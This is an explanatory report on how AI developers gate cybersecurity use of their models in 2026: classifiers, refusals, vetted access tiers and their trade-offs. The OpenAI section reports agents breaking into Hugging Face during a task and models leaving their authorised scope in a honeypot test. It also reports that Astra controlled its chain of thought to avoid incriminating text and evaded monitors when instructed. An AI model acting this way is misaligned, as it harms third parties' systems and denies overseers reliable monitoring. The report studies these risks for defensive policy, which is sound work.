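# How AI developers compete over access for cybersecurity users, and what it does to safety

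## Why AI developers block security work, and how vetting lifts the block

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computer systems from people who would break into them, spy on them or disable them. Much of this work is finding mistakes in software before attackers do, and AI models have become very good at it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and 76% that November. In these practice exercises, the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

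Attackers can use the same models for the same search. The companies that sell the most capable models therefore block a good deal of security work by default, then lift some of the blocks for users after checking who they are and what work they are doing. This is called vetted access. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google all run programmes of this kind. They also compete for the same customers, in a market that the research firm Gartner expects to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

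### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that can make the software do something its owner does not want. Such flaws can go unnoticed for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

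An exploit is code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a page's code then used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 could wrongly assume the position was inside the list and omit its usual check, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else. The skipped safety check is the vulnerability, and a web page written to trigger it and take control of the memory would be the exploit. The exploit would generally need a second vulnerability to escape the compartment in which V8 confines such damage. OpenAI's model found both flaws, and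 Google repaired the first after OpenAI reported them.

Defenders also write exploits, because a suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless in practice and a working exploit shows that it isn't. In penetration testing, a tester attacks a whole system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The tester may break into a server to see what an intruder could do there, and Shao points out that the same methods work in a malicious attack.

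A security tester differs from an intruder in permission and purpose, and a developer cannot determine either from the text of a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might type to repair the code and a thief might type about someone else's code. Adding "I have permission" does not help, since both can add it. Security work that serves defenders and attackers equally is called dual-use, and nearly all the argument over access concerns it.

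In July 2026, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the work Anthropic blocked into two categories. "Prohibited use" covered work with little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk. "High-risk dual use" covered work with real defensive applications, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive tools. Anthropic blocked both by default, and users could apply to have the block lifted only for dual-use work. Neither category covered ordinary secure programming. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone could use its public models to review code, patch known issues or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but analysing malware or checking that an exploit works might trigger a block.

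### Where a request can stop

A request can fail at three points, and users often cannot tell which one stopped them.

One block is the model's own refusal, which involves no outside component. Developers train their models to decline certain requests. OpenAI's standard example is a request to steal someone's login details.

Another is the cyber classifier, a separate automatic filter that reads requests or answers and blocks those that look like risky cyber activity. Sometimes the user gets a worse answer from a weaker model instead of an error message. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written in early 2026 for users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, explains that the filter sent high-risk traffic to an older model with weaker cyber skills. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5, the public model it launched in June 2026. Its filters could pass a cyber, biology or chemistry query to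 the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

A developer can set a classifier to be more or less suspicious. Anthropic describes this setting as a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier blocks because they are not clearly safe, even though they are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, which are called false positives. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and its product manager Dianne Penn conceded in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that some legitimate security work might suffer. False positives also affect people outside security. When Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

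The last point at which a developer can block work is the account, where it judges the user's record as well as the single request. In early 2026, a user whose account had triggered OpenAI's safeguards could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex and regain it by joining the vetted programme, though OpenAI said it planned to move to request-by-request checks in most cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, reports that the company still trained the model to be stricter about refusing requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

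OpenAI built up these layers as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as "High" for cyber capability on its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

### What vetting changes and what it leaves in place

Developers check applicants' identities and also ask organisations about their work. Individuals who apply to OpenAI show a government ID and go through know-your-customer checks like those banks run on new clients. According to Biometric Update, the company also looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. In the December 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, and for a description of what their security team does. Those that want to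 do offensive testing must also show evidence that they already do it professionally. Google runs background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

Approval then acts on the three layers unevenly. The classifier is the easiest to change, because it sits outside the model and the developer can loosen it or switch it off for chosen accounts. The trained refusal stays where it is until somebody trains a different model. OpenAI put numbers on this in August 2026, when it split vetted access into two access tiers, levels with their own entry conditions and permitted work. Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, removed the filter from the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red, for authorised offensive testing, offered a model specially trained to refuse less. OpenAI then measured how often each setup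 complied with advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login:

| Setup | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filter removed (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier special model (Daybreak Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new special model (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Nearly all of the gain on these requests came from retraining the model, not from removing the filter. Blue may still be useful for other work. OpenAI chose the test requests from the work that Red exists for, so the 2.0% doesn't show how Blue handles malware analysis or incident response. The table also doesn't measure skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model on another of OpenAI's internal tests, which scored the finding and reporting of vulnerabilities.

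Vetting gives an approved account more access than an ordinary user has, whereas a flagged account gets less. The approval covers a particular account or organisation, and a person cannot transfer it to another. Under the rules in force at the end of November 2026, OpenAI reduces its safeguards only after an administrator has enabled the option and the user has turned it on for the request.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies still apply in full to approved users, and what the policies allow depends on authorisation. For example, OpenAI allows users to run a penetration test on their own server but not on a stranger's. Anthropic prohibits some uses at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and any request with a stated malicious intent. Both companies also warn approved users that permitted work may still be blocked.

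Monitoring matters more once the filter is gone, because the developer can then only notice misuse after it has started. To do this, the developer needs a record of users' requests and answers, and keeping that record for a time is called data retention. Anthropic requires it for vetted users so that it can detect bad actors, and by default its staff can review what its automatic systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models may use the programme with zero data retention, where the developer keeps nothing. OpenAI handles retention separately from vetting, and its approval does not include zero data retention.

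### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate work

Simple arithmetic explains why developers bother with vetting instead of just building a better filter. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 cyber requests, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious. A filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. It stops 9,900 malicious requests and lets 100 through, but it also blocks 49,500 of the 990,000 legitimate requests. Five out of every six blocked requests are therefore legitimate. This happens because of the base rate. Legitimate requests are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more blocks than a high catch rate among the malicious ones.

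If a vetted group sends 100,000 requests and only 1 in 10,000 is malicious, lifting the filter for that group unblocks about 5,000 legitimate requests and lets about 10 malicious ones through.

| Whose filter comes off | Legitimate requests freed | Extra malicious requests let through | Freed per malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (1,000,000 requests, 1% malicious) | 49,500 | 9,900 | 5 |
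| Vetted users (100,000 requests, 0.01% malicious) | about 5,000 | about 10 | about 500 |
| "Vetted" users, if vetting screens out nobody (100,000 requests, 1% malicious) | 4,950 | 990 | 5 |

The last row shows that the gain depends on vetting. The filter is the same in all three rows, so the whole gain comes from the drop in the malicious share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If attackers pass the checks as easily as anyone else, the gain is zero. Attackers also have a particular reason to try to pass the checks or steal an approved account, since it is worth more to them than an ordinary one. This is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to hold a physical security key, a small device that, unlike a password, a thief cannot copy.

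The example simplifies in other ways, so its ratio of 500 to 1 does not settle whether the trade is a good one. It gives vetted users the same 5% error rate as everyone else, although a penetration tester's requests look far more like attacks than the average programmer's, so vetting probably frees more work than the table shows. It assumes that an attacker asks once and gives up. It also counts every request equally, but ten malicious requests might all belong to one break-in at a hospital, and blocking a legitimate request might delay a defender by two minutes or leave a serious flaw unrepaired.

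Published figures don't fit this calculation neatly either. Anthropic said, and Forrester repeats, that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, but that figure includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones, and covers biology and chemistry too. In September 2026 Anthropic said the cyber safeguards on the successor model, Fable 5.1, would intervene about 60% less often per session for users of its coding tool. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, reports this as 60% fewer false positives, but interventions can include correct blocks too.

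### What developers compete on

By the summer of 2026, many security workers were meeting high refusal rates on all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This gave them reason to compare developers. A developer that wants their business can adjust who qualifies for access, which models and tasks approved users can access, and what those users give up in return.

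Developers admit users in different ways, from drawing up a short list themselves to letting individuals apply through a form. In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted individuals, but only into their lowest tier.

Developers differ in the models they offer vetted users as much as in their entry conditions. Vetted users may get the developer's strongest general model with fewer blocks, a model trained for offensive work, or a small, cheap model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google DeepMind (2026) offered to governments and trusted partners in July. The value of vetting also depends on which tasks it permits and what the public can do without it. Any user may use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities but not to write exploits, so a team that only needs to find vulnerabilities has less reason to apply.

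In return for access, users hand over identity documents and usually let the developer store their work, which is awkward for a security testing firm whose records describe its clients' weaknesses. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires organisations in the Red tier to use single sign-on, one centrally managed login for all staff, and Google DeepMind expects its partners to track which employees use the model and how. These conditions help developers catch misuse, but they also give honest customers a reason to try a rival.

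### Main steps in 2026

- **5 February:** OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot based on identity checks.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview.
- **2 June:** Anthropic adds 150 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).
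- **9 June:** Axios reports the launch of Claude Fable 5 with deliberately conservative cyber safeguards.
- **21 July:** Google DeepMind introduces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners.
- **10 August:** OpenAI divides vetted access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.
- **25 August:** ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports wider access for defenders.
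- **2 September:** Google opens its Fairwind Program, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026).
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, its first model at "Critical", the level above "High" for cyber capability.
- **6 October:** Anthropic relaunches its Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers.
- **5 November:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers, as Shao reports.

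## OpenAI: broad access by identity check, narrowed as models grew stronger

OpenAI designed its programme to admit large numbers of people. It started with an automated identity check in February 2026, and by April it was extending vetted access to thousands of individual defenders. Each new generation of models was better at breaking into systems, and OpenAI attached more conditions to the strongest ones. By the end of November, individuals who passed the checks could get fewer blocks on GPT-6 Sol, but not on its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, or on the more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra.

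### Trusted Access for Cyber, February to April

The pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, launched alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and had two routes. Individuals could verify their identity to meet fewer blocks on the ordinary model. Researchers and teams that needed more permissive access could ask to join a separate, invitation-only group. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

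Competition was already part of OpenAI's reasoning. The company expected several developers to offer capable cyber models soon, including some open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. OpenAI wanted defenders to have its own models before such tools became common.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing for only a selected group of organisations, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. The new model could help with binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Malware analysts need this because they usually don't have the source code of the malware they study.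 Attackers can use the same technique to look for flaws in commercial products.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to users in the highest tiers, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned them to expect limits where it could not see how they used the model, as with zero data retention or access through another company's platform.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. Smaller firms, such as the vulnerability research specialist Trail of Bits, appeared mainly among the recipients of the credits. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and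 the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its skills and safeguards.

### The case for letting many people in

OpenAI made its fullest argument for wide access in the April announcement and added to it in June. It questioned how much protection a developer gains by withholding a model, since software was full of vulnerabilities before AI and existing models can already find some of them. OpenAI had also seen people get much stronger results from existing models by giving them better tooling and more computing time. Withholding the newest model therefore denies defenders an advantage while leaving attackers able to use the models they already have.

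The people who most need the advantage are often hard to identify in advance. A bank runs software that other people wrote, and tiny teams maintain much of it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. A flaw in one popular networking library can expose thousands of products built on it. If an AI developer gives its best model only to large organisations, the people who could repair the library may not have access, which would leave those organisations exposed to the flaw.

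OpenAI also did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to grant access by clear, objective criteria, such as proof of identity, that apply equally to a freelance researcher and a bank and that software can increasingly check. In its view, the danger of a request depends on the user as well as the model, so a developer can reduce risk by learning more about its users and watching what they do, without having to keep the group small.

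Verifying who someone is gives only weak evidence of how they will use an exploit, since a criminal with no record passes the same check as anyone else. Identity checks probably work mostly by making misuse traceable, because the developer then knows whose account to close and whom to report. That should deter someone with a career to lose, but it should do much less to deter a state-backed group using a stolen or invented identity.

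OpenAI itself raised a second difficulty in June. It wrote that defenders already had more findings than they could repair, so finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so a better flaw-finding model helps attackers immediately but helps defenders only as fast as they can write and install patches. OpenAI responded by paying for some of the repair work. It set up Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, in which security researchers check both findings and patches before they reach the maintainers of open-source projects. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of accepted patches. That is useful, but small compared with the number of flaws the models were finding.

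Even in April, OpenAI supported wide access for only some of its models. It judged its safeguards good enough for broad release of its general models, and expected versions of those safeguards to be good enough for the stronger models coming next. It thought models trained to be permissive needed tighter control. This division was easy to defend while the general models were clearly less useful to an attacker than the permissive ones.

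### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Daybreak

In May OpenAI offered three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with an example in which a user asks for an exploit for a published vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. With ordinary access to GPT-5.5, the request is either blocked or answered with something safer, such as a scanner that checks whether a site runs an affected version. With vetted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

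The user then asks for the exploit to run against a live website. GPT-5.5 with vetted access declines and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. The third level, the new GPT-5.5-Cyber, builds the attack. The request contains a web address but no evidence that the user is authorized to attack it. Whether the answer is acceptable therefore depends on safeguards outside the conversation: the checks on the customer, the agreed scope of the work and the monitoring of the account.

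Because so much depended on those outside checks, OpenAI gave the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. From 1 June, it also required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security. For users with ordinary vetted access, its safeguards still blocked credential theft, techniques for hiding or staying in a system, malware deployment and attacks on third parties.

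The May preview was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more skilled. The full version, on 22 June, was both. OpenAI published these scores:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

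The largest gain is in writing exploits, the task closest to an actual attack. Some of that gain may reflect fewer refusals more than greater skill, since a model that refuses to write an exploit fails the task.

By then OpenAI was using the name Daybreak for the whole effort, which included vetted access and Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes repairs. It also opened a partner programme that let security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build GPT-5.5 with vetted access into their own products. Only the vendors can use the model directly, but their customers, including small companies, can get some of the benefit without applying, and OpenAI has fewer parties to check.

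In the June announcement, OpenAI also listed partnerships with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The announcement only partly supports the claim that OpenAI gave EU institutions access in May, before Anthropic did. OpenAI dates the partnerships to "the past month", about 22 May to 22 June, so they could equally have begun in late May or in June. OpenAI doesn't mention Anthropic there, so the announcement can't settle which company was first.

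### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and a model that rarely refuses

Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was meant to refuse less, still refused too often. OpenAI responded on 10 August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it offered through the new Daybreak Red tier. On an internal test that OpenAI built to measure refusals, GPT-5.6-Cyber had a 95.0% completion rate on advanced requests, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The completion rate measures how often a model responds, and each model ran at the highest reasoning level available to the public.

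One published example is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so a thief who has them may not need a password. A penetration tester might use the tool to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, but GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. For customers who do this kind of work, the access tier largely determines whether the model will help with it at all.

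The results on skill were less one-sided. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on ExploitBench, a harder test that leaves more of the V8 browser engine's defences switched on, under the standard limit of 300 steps. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software, where it found three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database. In an operating system's kernel, the core that controls access to the rest of the machine, it found over 400 vulnerabilities that could give an intruder higher privileges.

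Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published this testimonial in its launch announcement, and SpecterOps was an early partner, so it is weak evidence about typical customers. It does suggest that refusals had been slowing specialists down.

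In August both tiers were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI had also begun to worry about the model itself, and warned that models with fewer safeguards carried added risk from misalignment, where a model does something that neither its user nor its developer intended. It urged customers to switch its coding tool Codex to a mode that reviews actions needing extra permissions before the model carries them out.

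### Limits on GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI had already begun to restrict the release of its general models by the time the new tiers opened. The push to restrict GPT-5.6 came from the US government, which asked the company to give the model to vetted partners first. In June, OpenAI had said that it was continuing to talk with the government about upcoming releases and working with two White House offices to carry out a recent executive order. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July.

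The next limit came from OpenAI's own tests. On 7 August, three days before the new tiers opened, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

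OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also extended monitoring for risky actions to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios reported that the company was delaying the model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, and by then it had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

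Outside tests support the view that Astra was a large step up. The security lab Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave the model 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with Astra. They are more useful for judging the risk when a developer lifts the safeguards for a customer.

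OpenAI released Astra widely but used safeguards to restrict much of its cyber capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that not all users had access to the same capabilities. OpenAI had made the model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. It also monitored for misalignment whenever an outside customer used Astra with tools, which it said took significant computing power.

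Part of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. This monitoring was less reliable for Astra, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that text and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors, though only when OpenAI instructed it to, and it broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The less reliable monitoring still matters because Astra was also more dangerous, and a developer that lifts its filters depends more on monitoring.

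Astra also ended the April arrangement, in which the general models could go to everybody and the permissive ones to a few. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the same vetting may no longer be enough. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests from vetted users is malicious. If a new model makes each legitimate request twice as valuable and each malicious one ten times as harmful, the ratio of benefit to harm falls to a fifth of what it was. To restore it, the vetting would have to reduce the malicious share to 1 in 50,000, and identity document checks are unlikely to improve that much.

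### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released its next special model on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes, trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI based the model on Astra and gave it the same Critical rating, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI tried the model on real software that developers and security researchers had been inspecting and securing for years. With its help, researchers developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which many servers run on. Shao reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

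The 948 exploits are more than five times as many as researchers produced with GPT-5.6 Sol in a July study. The count also depends on how many flaws the researchers started with and how much computing time they used, so it does not mean the model is five times as skilled. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla has since fixed many of them, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026).

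It is less clear how much better GPT-6 Cyber is than Astra. OpenAI reported that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks, while Irregular found the two broadly comparable, with GPT-6 Cyber ahead on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges. If Irregular is right, GPT-6 Cyber's main advantage for most work is that it refuses less, and Astra with its blocks lifted deserves nearly the same caution. OpenAI's later access rules fit that reading.

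At launch, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, their API requests had to come from approved networks, so a stolen password or key would not be enough to use the model from elsewhere. OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Red customers over the following weeks and create a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

In the same announcement, OpenAI loosened access to older models. It made GPT-5.6-Cyber, then three months old, available to every Red customer. It also gave more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

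OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep widening access where it could. Shao describes security as an important way for the company to increase sales to businesses, and notes that its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, came from the cybersecurity software industry.

### The test of staying within scope

GPT-6 Cyber's training addressed the risk that a penetration tester's agent could attack a stranger's system without the tester intending it. Vetting customers cannot prevent this. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task, with no malicious customer involved.

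OpenAI built a test for this problem, called ExploitGym Honeypot. OpenAI gives the model a hard task and deliberately places weakly protected support services within its reach. Attacking any of them counts as leaving the authorised scope. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the authorised scope in 0.07% of graded runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%, according to Riley. With the instructions OpenAI would use in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber did not leave it in any run.

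The comparison is good evidence that training reduced one tendency, leaving the permitted scope, since both models had the same opportunity to do so and the older one did it nearly eighty times as often. It also shows that the older model had a serious problem. A customer running 10,000 tasks under similar conditions would expect GPT-5.6-Cyber to leave its scope about 550 times, and GPT-6 Cyber about 7 times. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers on the day it published these results.

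The result of zero violations deserves more caution, because its strength as evidence depends on the number of runs. If the instructions had no effect and the true rate stayed at 0.07%, a series of 1,000 runs would still contain no violations about half the time.

Real work may also differ from the honeypot test, where the forbidden services are clearly forbidden. A real client may own a website but rent the server it runs on, or forget to list a system that belongs to a supplier, so the model would have to judge what is in scope. A capable model might also recognise an artificial set-up and behave better in it than elsewhere. It is not known whether GPT-6 Cyber does this, and Astra's greater control over its written reasoning makes such questions harder to answer.

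Above all, the test measures whether the model stays within the scope the user sets. An attacker with an approved account could name a victim's server as the authorised target, and a model that always stayed within scope would attack it. Better model behaviour therefore cannot replace checks on who is using the model.

### Who could use what at the end of November

The rules in force on 30 November reflect both the wish for wide access and the worry about the strongest models. Even without approval, any user could ask for secure code review, threat modelling (working out how an attacker might approach a system) and patches. OpenAI recommended Blue for malware analysis, incident response and the checking of patches, and Red for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. What each tier changed depended on the model:

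| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer blocks | Fewer blocks |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer blocks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer blocks |
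| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing approved users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer blocks |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer blocks, with separate approval |

The Sol models show the change most clearly. Blue lifts blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol for anyone in the tier. On GPT-6.1 Sol, it lifts them only inside an organisation that also has Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Sol requires Red itself.

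Individuals lost the most access. In August they could get approval for either tier, but by the end of November they could apply only for Blue, although OpenAI noted that some might still have Red as an exception. An individual researcher in Blue faced fewer blocks on GPT-6 Sol but the same safeguards as any other customer on GPT-6.2 Astra. The published rules for the original GPT-6 Astra are hard to reconcile with the early access OpenAI announced for individual researchers on 5 November. The early-access group may have had separate terms, or OpenAI may have changed its mind during the month.

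These restrictions might loosen. GPT-5.6-Cyber went from limited availability to the whole Red tier in three months, and OpenAI plans the same for GPT-6 Cyber. Both tiers had also reached Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, with models from the GPT-5.6 generation, although in April OpenAI had been wary of platforms where it could see less. If this pattern continues, vetted defenders will eventually get each model, but some months after its first release. How much the delay matters depends on whether attackers can get an equally good model in the meantime, either from another developer or as an open-weight model.

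OpenAI's basis for approval has also changed. In April it wanted objective criteria that software could check. By November it was also weighing the intended use, the risk and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion requires a judgement about how useful the applicant is, and seems likely to favour a large security vendor over an unknown researcher. OpenAI also warns that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

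## Anthropic: a few chosen organisations first, then three tiers open to applicants

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave its strongest model to about 50 organisations it had chosen. Six months later it opened three access tiers to applicants, and individuals could apply for the lowest. OpenAI was adding conditions to its newest models over the same months, so by December the usual description of OpenAI as open and Anthropic as closed no longer fit the two programmes well.

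### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill at security work to its strength in coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all the flaws without human steering.

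Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once the company releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them in April, though a match does not show how serious the flaw is.

Anthropic withheld the model because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, which would do less damage if they failed. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models.

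In March, before the launch, Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post that called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Shares in seven security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by 5% to 11% as investors worried that AI would replace their products. Those two companies then became launch partners, alongside Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could search open-source code as well as their own.

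Members could also join or run competing programmes. JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks joined OpenAI's programmes, and Google later opened its own.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A scan that read 10 million tokens of code and wrote 1 million tokens of analysis would therefore cost $375. Split evenly among the first 50 or so members, the full $100 million would come to about $2 million each, enough for more than 5,000 such scans, so cost was unlikely to hold members back at first.

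### The case for a head start

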